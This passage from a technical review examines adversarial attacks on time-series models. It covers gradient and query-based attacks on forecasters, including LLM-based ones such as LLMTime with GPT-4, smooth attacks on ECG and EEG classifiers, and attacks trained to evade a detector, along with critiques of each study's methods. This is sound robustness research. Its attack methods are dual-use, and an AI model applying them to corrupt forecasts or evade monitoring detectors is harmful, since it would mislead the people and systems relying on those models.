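| Twice as large | 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Steady drift | 0.78 | 0.15 | −0.17 | 0.60 |
| Last quarter shifted | 0.29 | −3.76 | −6.16 | 0.01 |

The paper's abstract calls the changes in forecasts "significant and controllable". The table supports this for TimesFM, and for Moirai when the target changes the whole forecast. For UniTS, trying to shift only the last quarter of the forecast left it about seven times as far from the target as before. A target that shifts only a quarter of the steps is close to the original forecast, and any unwanted movement in the other steps adds to the distance. Sign steps make this worse because they always have the same length and can overshoot a nearby target. An attacker could avoid negative scores by keeping the best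 series found so far, with the original as one of the candidates.

Gradient-free attacks have also beaten PGD in another study. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, attacked SpaceTime, a forecaster that carries a running state from one reading to the next. Their PGD uses the squared error against the true future, starts from a perturbation of zero and follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. If the model's own forecast were the label, the gradient would be zero at the start and the attack would never move. They also built attacks that exploit the model's nearly linear response to small changes, without gradients or access to the model. These caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size, but the gap may be due as much to the small steps as to the strength of the new attacks.

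### Language-model forecasters

Some forecasters are language models that treat a series as text and continue it number by number. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attacks them using only queries to the model. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a paper on defending such forecasters, describes this work as the first attack framework for them.

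Liu, Jiang and colleagues first write the attack as pushing the output away from the model's own forecast. They then replace this with a target: random Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the input. With no access to gradients, they estimate one in three steps:

1. Add a small random signal θ to the series and query the model again.
2. Measure how much the distance to the target changed, and divide this change by each entry of θ.
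3. Take a sign step of size ε using the result.

Dividing one number by every entry of θ gives a gradient whose signs are those of θ, or all of their opposites. If the attack uses only one θ, as this description suggests, it picks a random pattern of ups and downs and the second query only decides whether to reverse it. On a linear model with 96 inputs of equal weight, a random pattern moves the forecast about a tenth as far as a true sign step. (A step towards a target should also subtract the sign, whereas the printed formula adds it.)

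The models read 96 values and forecast 48, and each value could change by 2% of the dataset's mean. The forecasters included LLMTime, which prompts a general language model such as GPT-4; TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to series; and TimeGPT, which trains on time series from scratch. iTransformer and TimesNet are ordinary, much smaller forecasters. Each cell gives the mean absolute error on clean data, with Gaussian noise of the same intensity, and under attack:

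| Forecaster | Electricity transformer (ETTh1) | Istanbul traffic | Exchange rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.202 / 0.213 / 0.232 | 0.779 / 0.864 / 1.214 | 0.152 / 0.182 / 0.199 |
| TimeLLM | 0.202 / 0.231 / 0.248 | 1.013 / 1.221 / 1.328 | 0.188 / 0.194 / 0.256 |
| TimeGPT | 0.192 / 0.193 / 0.198 | 1.201 / 1.204 / 1.218 | 0.368 / 0.413 / 0.556 |
| iTransformer | 0.218 / 0.216 / 0.226 | 0.995 / 1.015 / 1.034 | 0.151 / 0.166 / 0.178 |
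| TimesNet | 0.202 / 0.202 / 0.213 | 1.022 / 1.035 / 1.047 | 0.184 / 0.195 / 0.194 |

The attack did more harm than noise in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The margin was often small, which fits an attack that uses only slightly more information than noise does. GPT-4's error on the Istanbul data rose the most in the table, by 56% under attack and 11% under noise. On the traffic data, GPT-4 was the most accurate of the five models before the attack and less accurate than the two small forecasters after it.

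The language models in the test date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers still use the attack to test defences. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes how it could affect an energy market, where false readings from an electricity meter would bias the forecasts that guide buying and selling.

### Forecasts that include their own uncertainty

Some models output a probability distribution for each future value. Take a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood,

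J = log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

If the attacker uses the mean of the clean forecast as the label, the squared term contributes no gradient. The log σ term still contributes ∇σ/σ, so FGSM raises σ, making the forecast less certain without deliberately moving its mean. An attacker who wants to move the mean can push μ up or down directly. Drawing the label at random from the forecast distribution also works, and adds label noise that grows with the model's uncertainty.

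In 2020, Dang-Nhu and colleagues studied attacks that make such models over- or underestimate, according to *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026). In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) tested defences for DeepAR, a recurrent network of this type. One defence adds random noise to every observation during training. Because the training windows come from one long series, the noise affects both the inputs and the values to be predicted. Models trained this way were also more accurate on unattacked data.

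### Attacking in real time

An attacker on a live data stream must decide at each moment whether to act, with only recent readings to go on. INTARG, the attack of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, uses the model's uncertainty to choose. The target is a small convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. The attacker has full access to it and proceeds as follows:

1. For each new reading, compute an interval that should contain the next value with a set probability. A separate set of past data corrects the interval's width.
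2. Compare the width with those of recent intervals.
3. If it is among the widest 10%, say, apply FGSM, BIM or a momentum variant to the input. Otherwise leave the input alone.

The attack takes place when the intervals are wide, which is when the forecast is least certain, often at peaks in demand. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments of high confidence, but they also say that the intervals widen in volatile periods.

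They report errors up to 2.42 times as high, but the comparison is with another attack that ignores uncertainty and alters a similar share of the readings. It is not with the clean forecast. For FGSM, the root mean squared errors on data scaled to between 0 and 1 were:

| ε | Household data, INTARG | Household data, other attack | Pecan Street data, INTARG | Pecan Street data, other attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
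| 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

The errors are measured only at the attacked moments. Since INTARG picks moments that are hard to forecast, the error there was probably high even without the attack, but the results tables don't include that clean error. Tripling ε raised INTARG's error on the household data by only 17%, while the other attack's error doubled. Much of INTARG's error may therefore have been there before the attack, although the error would also level off if the sign step overshot.

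Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues don't say which label they used in the loss. For FGSM at least, it can't be the model's own forecast, because the attack would then have changed nothing and the error would not depend on ε. If it was the recorded next value, the attack used a reading that a real-time attacker doesn't yet have.

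## Keeping a perturbed time series consistent and hard to notice

A recorded series has one value for each moment, so an attacker who tampers with the record can make only one change to each value. FGSM can violate this constraint when it attacks a forecaster's input windows separately, because the windows overlap and it can push the same reading up in one window and down in the next.

### Conflicting changes in overlapping windows

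Suppose a forecaster reads three values at a time and the series is 10, 12, 11, 13. The first window holds readings 1 to 3 and the second holds readings 2 to 4. With ε = 1 and some made-up gradients, the changes are:

| Reading | Value | Gradient, first window | Gradient, second window | Separate FGSM runs | Sum of gradients | One shared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | – | +1 | 0.5 | +1 |
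| 2 | 12 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +1 and −1 | 0.6 | +1 |
| 3 | 11 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1 and −1 | −0.7 | −1 |
| 4 | 13 | – | 0.6 | +1 | 0.6 | +1 |

The separate runs turn reading 2 into 13 for the first window and 11 for the second.

Such conflicts have two sources. As the window slides, a reading moves to an earlier position, where the model may give it a weight of the opposite sign. The gradient of the squared error is also proportional to the forecast minus the true value, so its sign flips when the model goes from forecasting too high to forecasting too low.

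An attacker whose program sits between the stored data and the model could still change the same past reading to a different value each time the model runs. Su and colleagues object that such repeated changes are easy to detect. Comparing each input with the previous one would be enough. An attacker who alters the sensor or the database has to choose one value for each reading anyway.

### One change per reading

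If the attacker wants the total loss over all windows to rise, the gradient for a reading vₜ is the sum of its gradients in every window that contains it:

gₜ = Σᵢ ∂Jᵢ/∂vₜ

A sign step on gₜ is then ordinary FGSM applied to the whole series instead of one window. In the example, the estimated first-order rise in the total loss is 2.8 when each window gets its own changes and 2.4 when the windows share one set.

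Su and colleagues build an iterated attack on this sum, called MI-TGAM. It repeats four steps ten times:

1. Cut the altered series into windows and compute the gradient for each window.
2. For each reading, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
3. Rescale the result and add it to a running total, as in MI-FGSM.
4. Move each reading by 1% of its value in the direction of the total's sign, and keep it within 10% of the original.

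As printed, step 4 is wrong for negative readings. The formula moves a reading vₜ by α · sign(ωₜ) · vₜ, where α is the step size and ωₜ is the running total. If vₜ is negative, the product has the wrong sign, so the step lowers the loss. The formula should multiply by |vₜ| instead of vₜ.

This would matter a great deal on standardised data, where about half of the values are negative. The squared errors in the paper are all below 1, which suggests that the forecasters worked on standardised data. The paper links no code for the attack, so readers can't check the formula against the program. But the program probably uses |vₜ| or applies the budget to the raw readings. The paper's definition of the budget includes the absolute value, and an attack that stepped the wrong way on half of the readings would probably not have beaten every other attack in the comparison.

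### How well the consistent attack works

Su and colleagues tested the attack on ETTh1 (electricity transformers), on electricity consumption and on road occupancy. The forecasters were FreTS, a network of plain fully connected layers; SegRNN, a recurrent network; TimesNet, which is convolutional; and iTransformer. All of them read 96 values and forecast the next 96. The table gives the average rise in squared error over the four models, first for a white-box attack and then for cross-model transfer:

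| Attack | ETTh1 (%) | Electricity (%) | Traffic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 6.1 / 4.3 | 8.0 / 4.4 | 3.1 / 0.6 |
| PGD | 4.6 / 3.1 | 5.4 / 2.7 | 1.9 / 0.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 6.4 / 4.3 | 8.4 / 4.1 | 3.1 / 0.6 |
| MI-TGAM | 10.9 / 6.5 | 25.7 / 8.0 | 9.5 / 2.1 |

The large figure for electricity owes much to iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%. The other three models' errors rose by 15% to 24%.

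The comparison is biased towards MI-TGAM because Su and colleagues made the other attacks consistent by randomly picking, for each reading, one of the changes that the attack had computed for separate windows. In the four-reading example, a random pick lowers the average rise in the loss from 2.4 to 1.8, because half the time it takes the worse change for reading 2. A fairer baseline would choose the direction by a vote across the windows, which takes no extra gradient computations.

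PGD did worse than the single FGSM step because its ten steps of 1% add up to exactly the 10% limit. A value that starts at a random point inside the limit therefore often stops short of the edge, and ends on average at three quarters of the permitted change. PGD's rise on ETTh1 is also three quarters of FGSM's.

Repeated steps generally added little. On the traffic data, FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM gave the same errors to three decimal places on all four models, so the gradient signs apparently never changed between steps. Against SegRNN on ETTh1, MI-TGAM had nearly its full effect after one round.

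Some attacks seemed to improve the forecasts. On the traffic data, five of the eight baselines lowered SegRNN's error. In the cross-model tests, MI-TGAM lowered it too, by 0.1% to 2.7%. The largest drop, 3.8%, came from an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which changed the other three models' errors by at most 0.4%. A small mismatch between the clean run and the attacked runs would explain these drops better than a helpful attack. SegRNN's reported clean error was 0.694. If its true clean error was 0.668, the same as under the Bayesian optimisation attack, then FGSM raised it by 4.2%, in line with the 3.8% to 4.8% on the other models.

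### What consistency costs the attacker

Su and colleagues also dropped the consistency rule and let each window have its own changes. On the traffic data with TimesNet as the target, FGSM raised the squared error by 85.9%. With the rule and the random pick, FGSM raised it by 3.8% and MI-TGAM by 15.5%, so the best consistent attack did less than a fifth as much damage. Most tests of forecasters attack each window separately, so they can greatly overstate what an attacker could do by altering the record.

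The inconsistent changes also had little effect on other models. Changes computed on TimesNet raised the error of the other three models by an average of only 0.2% with FGSM, compared with 0.9% with MI-TGAM. Su and colleagues plotted the changes computed on all four models and found that MI-TGAM's followed similar paths across models, while MI-FGSM's differed widely.

The attack still needs information that a real-time attacker lacks. Its loss uses the true future values, and even if a surrogate label replaced them, the attacker would need later readings as inputs. The last window that contains a given reading starts at that reading, so it also holds the next 95 values, and its forecast covers 96 more. To compute the sum for one reading, the attacker has to wait for 191 later ones, or almost eight days of hourly data. The method suits someone who alters an archive before a company tests its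 models on it. Someone who alters a live feed can change only the newest reading, and that change stays in every later window that contains the reading.

### Budgets in percent

If each value can change by at most 10%, the size of the allowed change depends on where the scale starts. A temperature of 20 °C can change by 2 °C. The same temperature is 68 °F, and 10% of that is 6.8 °F, or 3.8 °C. On standardised data, a reading at the average has the value 0 and can't change, while peaks and troughs can change the most.

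Su and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to make attacks on forecasters less noticeable. AAIM computes a change for the whole window, measures how much each reading matters by masking it, and keeps the changes only at the most important readings. TCA replaces BIM's clipping with a rule based on cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two series and ignores their scale. Both work on one window at a time, so neither solves the consistency problem.

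A change to a time series can be easy to see even when it alters only one reading. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) shows this by changing one pixel of a photograph and one value of a heartbeat recording, each by 37.72% of the range. The changed pixel is hard to spot, but the changed heartbeat value produces an obvious spike.

### Why a sign step shows on a curve

A sign step moves each value up or down by exactly ε, so it can change the difference between two neighbouring values by 2ε. At ε = 0.1, which removed about half of a ResNet's accuracy on the UCR datasets, that change is 0.2. In a sine wave that runs between −1 and 1 with 100 readings per cycle, neighbouring readings differ by at most 0.063. Wherever the gradient changes sign between neighbours, the attack can therefore add a jump about three times as large as any in the original.

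Much of this jaggedness barely raises the loss. If one reading has a gradient of 0.001 and the next has −0.001, a sign step of 0.1 still moves them 0.2 apart, but this raises the loss by only 0.0002. An attack could leave such readings alone, or move them along with their neighbours, and still raise the loss by almost as much.

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks*, describe the visible patterns as sawtooth and spikes, and report that people find smoother changes harder to see. One way to get them is to subtract a penalty from the attacker's loss for differences between neighbouring changes, such as

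λ Σₜ |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changes of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 cost 0.6λ, while four changes of 0.1 cost nothing.

A smooth change can still be suspicious if the altered series no longer looks like its class. To check this, Wang and colleagues divide the altered series' distance from the average series of its own class by the typical distance of that class's members from their average. They compute the same ratio for the class the model now predicts, then divide the first ratio by the second. If the altered series is 3 from its own class's average, where 2 is typical, and 8 from the predicted class's average, where 4 is typical, the result is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A value above 1 means that the series now resembles the predicted class more than its own, so the model's answer is no longer much of a mistake. The measure works less well when the same pattern occurs at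 different times in different series, because averaging them blurs it.

### Smooth attacks on heart signals

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise with 88% accuracy. Plain PGD fooled the network but left square waves in the recordings that a heart does not produce.

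Their alternative keeps the sign step and applies it to a hidden series θ, which it smooths before adding it to the recording:

x′ = x + (1/5) Σⱼ θ ∗ Kⱼ

Here ∗ replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The five kernels Kⱼ are bell-shaped sets of weights that cover 5 to 19 readings. The attack starts from the PGD perturbation, takes 40 sign steps on θ and clips θ to the budget after each one. Since the weights in each kernel sum to 1, the smoothed change never exceeds the budget either.

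Smoothing a PGD perturbation after the attack would be simpler, but it would cancel its rapidly alternating parts. Optimising θ through the smoothing avoids this. By the chain rule, the gradient for each entry of θ is a weighted average of the gradients for nearby readings, so the attack favours stretches of readings whose gradients have the same sign.

The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Han and colleagues then gave two specialists, one in the heart's electrical activity, pairs of original and altered recordings. On average, the specialists judged that both recordings showed the same class in 246.5 of 250 pairs. They picked out the altered recording in 95% of pairs for plain PGD and 62% for the smooth attack, while guessing would give 50%. Based on two judges and 100 pairs, the smooth changes were hard to see but probably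 not invisible.

The altered values need not be exact. Han and colleagues added random noise to one altered recording, smoothed it again and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified all 1,000 versions. The same procedure also produced working adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. This makes the attack more practical, because it would still work despite a small error in injecting the signal.

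*ECGadv* (2019) surveyed online workers to compare ways of limiting the change, and most found perturbations limited by smoothness less noticeable than those limited by Euclidean length. The study also showed 48 recordings to three cardiologists, who gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original. The cardiologists diagnosed from the intervals between peaks, and most of the changes lay in the valleys. They attributed the changes they noticed to instrument noise.

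### Attacks trained against a detector

People are not the only ones who might notice an attack. A defender can train a second network, a detector, to tell altered series from clean ones, and the sawtooth of a sign attack gives it an easy pattern to learn. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, add the detector to the attacker's loss:

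xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · sign(∇ₓ[J(xₜ, y) − α log D(xₜ)])

D is the detector's estimated probability that the series is altered, and α sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The detector is trained on clean series and on series altered by the ordinary iterated attack. Whenever its accuracy exceeds 90%, the attack's step is reduced by 20% and training continues, so that the detector learns to catch increasingly weak changes.

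If s is the detector's score before it is converted to the probability D, the gradient of −log D is −(1 − D)∇s. The push to hide is therefore strongest when D is near 0 and the series already passes as clean. It almost vanishes when D is near 1, so it would give little help once the series has been detected. The attack starts from a clean series, where D is usually low, so the push acts from the first step. A term in log(1 − D) would behave the opposite way.

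Sokerin and colleagues tested six UCR datasets and four kinds of classifier, including the state-space model S4. In the table, efficiency is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score and concealability is 1 minus the detector's, so higher is better for the attacker in both:

| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary iterated FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM, an earlier attack with a smoothness penalty | 0.618 | 0.641 |
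| Detector term, added as in the formula | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Detector term, harmonic mean of the two losses | 0.819 | 0.800 |

Hiding from the detector cost the attacker only a little damage, and using the detector directly worked better than asking for smoothness. (The same idea failed with SimBA, which changes values at random and so leaves the detector little to learn.)

The test makes the attacker look stronger than a real one for three reasons. The attacker has the detector's gradients. The detector was trained only on the ordinary attacks and never retrained on the concealed ones. Sokerin and colleagues also chose the best settings and stopping point for each attack using the detector's outputs. In addition, the formula doesn't limit the total change. Forty steps of 0.05, the largest step they tried, could move a value by 2, so in some runs only the detector term may have kept the series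 realistic.

### Correlated channels and normalised inputs

A perturbation budget can also come from knowledge of the sensors. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles out of the beam, and each crystal has to sit at a precise angle. While a crystal turns, two monitors record beam losses, and a small convolutional network classifies a sliding window of both signals to show operators where the crystal lines up. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, attacked this network to test its robustness to plausible noise.

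Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once, while electronic noise affects each separately. The perturbation for channel c at time t, measured in standard deviations of that channel, is therefore

δₜ,c = 0.10 · uₜ + 0.02 · wₜ,c

with every u and w between −1 and 1. Each channel can move by up to 0.12, but the two can move apart by at most 0.04. An ordinary limit of 0.12 per value would let them move apart by 0.24. PGD needs no change for this budget, because it can take its sign steps on u and w. The gradient for uₜ is a weighted sum of the two channels' gradients at that moment, just as MI-TGAM adds up gradients over windows.

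Before the network receives a window, the program also subtracts the window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and fills short windows with zeros at the front. An attack on this prepared input can produce a window that no raw signal could. For example, raising every prepared value by 0.1 gives a window with a mean of 0.1, but the program always returns windows with a mean of 0. If the attacker raised the raw signal by a constant, the program would remove the change. Normalising each window is standard in time-series classification, so other tests risk the same error.

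Fink and colleagues measured the error this causes with two attack libraries, ART and Foolbox. The network was 93.9% accurate on clean data. The last column counts an altered input only if it still fools the whole program:

| What the attack ignores | Library | Accuracy the library reports (%) | Accuracy of the real program (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | ART | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| That the mean and deviation change | ART | 77.7 | 86.8 |
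| That the padding must stay zero | ART | 71.6 | 91.9 |
| Nothing | Foolbox | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Normalisation, padding and the link between channels | Foolbox | 9.5 | 76.7 |

A tester who ran PGD on the prepared input would conclude that the network fails almost completely. Oddly, the crudest attack did slightly more damage to the real program than the full attack (76.7% against 79.4%). Either the final check was looser than the paper describes, or the full attack missed some valid adversarial examples. Fink and colleagues say their figures are optimistic because PGD can fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

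Training the network further on attacked examples raised its accuracy under the full attack from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% with the budget doubled. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 94.3%.

Operators follow the network's predictions over a whole scan, so one misclassified window would look like a glitch. Fink and colleagues therefore searched for a single perturbation of the recording that would make the network misclassify windows 190 to 205 together. The perturbation changed the prediction from the correct alignment to a false one in all of these windows, and the probabilities changed smoothly from window to window. They tested only one recording, so the result shows that such runs of errors are possible but not how common they are.

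Keeping the perturbation consistent across windows probably weakens the attack less in classification than in forecasting. The correct class stays the same from one window to the next, and the network averages its filter outputs over time, so a pattern that causes a misclassification in one window has nearly the same effect one step later. In forecasting, the target changes with every step, and the model may weight a reading differently depending on its position in the window.

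## DeepFool on time series and graphs

FGSM limits the size of the perturbation and tries to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within that limit. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) developed for images, instead looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction. The size of that change estimates how robust the classifier is at that input.

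### The shortest way across a boundary

Take a classifier that computes one score f(x) and chooses between two classes by its sign. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where the score is zero. If f is linear with gradient w, the shortest step from x to the boundary runs along w:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

If the score is 2 and the gradient w is (3, 4), then ‖w‖₂² is 25 and the step is (−0.24, −0.32). The step has length 0.4 and lowers the score by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2, to zero.

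A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool recomputes the score and the gradient after each step and stops when the predicted class changes. On images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this usually took fewer than three steps. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, and it can approach the boundary without crossing it. For f(x) = x² − 1, starting at x = 2, the next points are 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, where the score is still positive. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02, which here moves the point to 0.98, across the boundary at x = 1.

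DeepFool starts from the class the model predicts, so it needs no true label. If that prediction is wrong, the attack may change it to the correct class, as can also happen when FGSM uses predicted labels.

### Several classes and a limit per value

With several classes, each class k has its own score fₖ. Let c be the predicted class. For every other class, DeepFool computes

f′ₖ = fₖ(x) − f_c(x)

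w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_c(x)

and estimates the distance to that class's boundary as |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂. It then steps towards the class l with the smallest distance:

r = (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₂²) · w′ₗ

The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 1 is a distance of 1 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of (3, 4), which has length 5, is only 0.4 away, so DeepFool chooses the latter. Because the attack picks the class itself, the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists it as untargeted only.

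If the attacker wants to keep the largest change to any single value small, the two-class step becomes

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w)

In the example ‖w‖₁ is 7, so each value moves by 2/7, or about 0.286, against the sign of its gradient. This is an FGSM step with ε calculated from the score. A guessed ε of 0.1 would only lower the score to 1.3, and 0.5 would lower it to −1.5, further than necessary.

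On GoogLeNet, FGSM was ten times faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations were about 25 times as long. The comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM's sign step isn't designed to keep the Euclidean length small, and because FGSM used the same ε for every image, the smallest that fooled 90% of them. On four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's by Euclidean length. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the per-value version of DeepFool and compared the largest change to any value, FGSM's were only 1.9 to 3 times as large.

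DeepFool divides by the size of the gradient, so a flat stretch of the score produces a huge step. FGSM avoids this because it discards the gradient's size. With a score of 2, DeepFool takes a step of length 0.4 if the gradient is (3, 4), but 40 if it is (0.03, 0.04). The same thing happens if the attacker uses probabilities as scores. For a two-class model whose lead before the softmax is z, the first step on the probabilities aims to change the lead by sinh(z), which is 3.6 for a lead of 2 and 74 for a lead of 5. Using the scores from before the softmax avoids this problem.

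### DeepFool on the UCR datasets

Wang and colleagues ran DeepFool and eight other attacks on LSTM classifiers for ten UCR datasets, using the standard settings of a public attack library. The table shows four of these attacks. The size of each change is given relative to the dataset's range of values, and the averages leave out the highest and the lowest dataset.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate (%) | Size of change (%) | Seconds per series |
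| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | Yes | 72.1 | 37.1 | 0.002 |
| DeepFool | Yes | 81.6 | 21.5 | 0.028 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 69.9 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Boundary Attack | No | 79.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

The success rate understates how often DeepFool worked. On four of the six two-class datasets, the rate equals the classifier's clean accuracy to the last digit, for example 74.00% on the heartbeat dataset ECG200 and 96.50% on ItalyPowerDemand. On the other two, it is lower by one series. We would expect this if the rate counts wrong answers and DeepFool changed practically every prediction, because with two classes, changing a wrong prediction makes it correct.

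DeepFool did worse on the size of its changes. Boundary Attack, which only queries the classifier and walks along the decision boundary, found changes a seventh as large. On four datasets DeepFool's changes were even larger than FGSM's. The worst case was ItalyPowerDemand, where DeepFool's change was 67.8% of the range, compared with 15.3% for FGSM and 7.1% for Boundary Attack. DeepFool therefore gives a poor estimate of the smallest change that fools these networks. Wang and colleagues blame the recurrent structure of the LSTM, which makes gradients hard to obtain. Division by very small gradients would explain the oversized steps more directly, but the published results don't include gradient sizes.

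DeepFool did much better on a small set of two-channel heart recordings, where it changed the signal by less than 1% of its range and matched the clean accuracy of 80%. However, the test had only 15 recordings.

### One pattern for every brain recording

The unsupervised FGSM of Zhang and Wu computes a new perturbation for each EEG recording and needs the complete recording to do so. By then it is too late to alter the signal. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, got round this with a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every recording as it arrives. One of their two methods puts DeepFool inside a loop:

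1. Start with an empty pattern v.
2. Take the training recordings one by one. If adding v does not yet change the predicted class, run DeepFool on the altered recording to find the smallest extra change that does.
3. Add this extra change to v, and cut v back to at most 0.2 per value.
4. Stop once v changes the predictions for 80% of the recordings, or after ten passes through the data.

The other method treats v as a set of weights to train. It lowers the average log-probability of the predicted class over batches of recordings, for up to 500 passes. The table gives results for two of the three networks they attacked, trained and tested on recordings from the same person. Each cell shows accuracy and then balanced accuracy, both in percent:

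| Dataset and target | No attack | Random noise | DeepFool pattern | Trained pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P300, EEGNet | 81 / 79 | 80 / 79 | 18 / 51 | 17 / 50 |
| P300, ShallowCNN | 80 / 75 | 80 / 74 | 46 / 62 | 20 / 51 |
| ERN, EEGNet | 76 / 73 | 69 / 64 | 32 / 51 | 30 / 50 |
| ERN, ShallowCNN | 70 / 68 | 69 / 67 | 52 / 57 | 40 / 53 |
| MI, EEGNet | 61 / 61 | 47 / 48 | 29 / 29 | 25 / 25 |
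| MI, ShallowCNN | 74 / 74 | 68 / 68 | 29 / 29 | 25 / 25 |

EEGNet's accuracy on P300 was 18% because the pattern made it put almost every recording in the rarer class. Its balanced accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. A linear model shows why a fixed pattern has this effect. Adding v shifts every score by the same amount, w·v, so a large enough shift puts every recording on the same side of the boundary. The tailored perturbations of Zhang and Wu can push each recording in its own direction, and they lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy on P300 to 38% with half the limit per value.

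The trained pattern was usually the stronger of the two, by a wide margin for ShallowCNN on P300. Liu and colleagues suggest that the DeepFool loop gets stuck because it processes one recording at a time, whereas training v targets the success rate over the whole dataset.

DeepFool patterns also worked on networks other than the one they came from, though their effect varied by task. In tests on people whose recordings the networks had not trained on, a pattern computed on a different network design cut accuracy on P300 from 67–69% to 24–35%. In the within-person tests on ERN, accuracy was 56–69% with such patterns and 69–76% without an attack.

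### A forecaster has no boundary to cross

A forecast is a number, so there is no class to change and no nearest boundary. The attacker has to create a boundary by deciding how large a shift counts as success. Let f be a single forecast value, g its gradient and τ the chosen threshold. The attack succeeds when

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + τ

To first order, a sign step of size ε raises the forecast by ε‖g‖₁, the most that this limit per value allows. Setting the rise equal to τ gives the smallest ε that works:

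ε = τ / ‖g‖₁, with δ = ε · sign(g)

This is DeepFool's per-value step with τ in place of the score. With g = (3, 4) and τ = 2, each input value rises by 2/7. To minimize the Euclidean length of the change instead, the attacker uses the step τg/‖g‖₂², which here is (0.24, 0.32). A nonlinear forecaster again needs several rounds, each with a fresh gradient and the remaining part of τ. Pushing the forecast down by τ takes the same ε to first order, so an attacker who doesn't care about the direction can try both and keep the smaller change.

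As in attacks that push a forecast up or down directly, the attacker doesn't need the true future, and the gradient doesn't vanish at the clean input. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) defines success for a regression network in the same way, as a shift of at least θ from the original output, but its loss is θ minus the size of the shift. An attack that followed this loss from the clean input would again start with a zero gradient. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) looks for the smallest change that raises the output to a chosen amount above the true value. That works in a test on old data, but an attacker who doesn't know the future would have to use the forecast in place of the true value.

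If an electricity forecast is typically off by 4 megawatts, τ should be a little over 8 megawatts, because pushing the forecast toward the true value raises the error only if the push is more than twice the clean error. With 96 past readings and an average absolute gradient of 0.5 per reading, ‖g‖₁ is 48, so ε = τ/‖g‖₁ is about 0.17 megawatts.

A forecast over many steps has several possible boundaries. An attacker who only needs one step to move by τ can compute τ/‖gₕ‖₁ for every step h and attack the step where it is smallest, just as DeepFool picks the nearest class. If the change in the whole forecast must reach a Euclidean length of τ, the attacker needs the smallest input change that achieves this. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) solves the reverse problem, maximising the length of the output change for a given budget. To first order, the best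 input change lies along the direction that the forecaster stretches most, and its length is τ divided by the stretch factor.

### The Graph Universal Attack

DeepFool needs a continuous input, so a graph attack based on it has to treat edges as continuous values and round them at the end. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) combined this approach with a universal perturbation in an attack called GUA, which looks for a small set of anchor nodes that works against any target. To attack a node, the attacker flips every edge between it and the anchors, adding missing edges and removing existing ones.

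A vector p holds one value between 0 and 1 for each node, and the relaxed edge between target i and node j is

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + pⱼ(1 − 2Aᵢⱼ)

The attack then proceeds much like the loop for brain recordings:

1. Start with p = 0.
2. Take the training nodes one by one. If the current p does not change a node's predicted class, run DeepFool on that node's edges, keeping the relaxed edges between 0 and 1, and add the resulting change to p.
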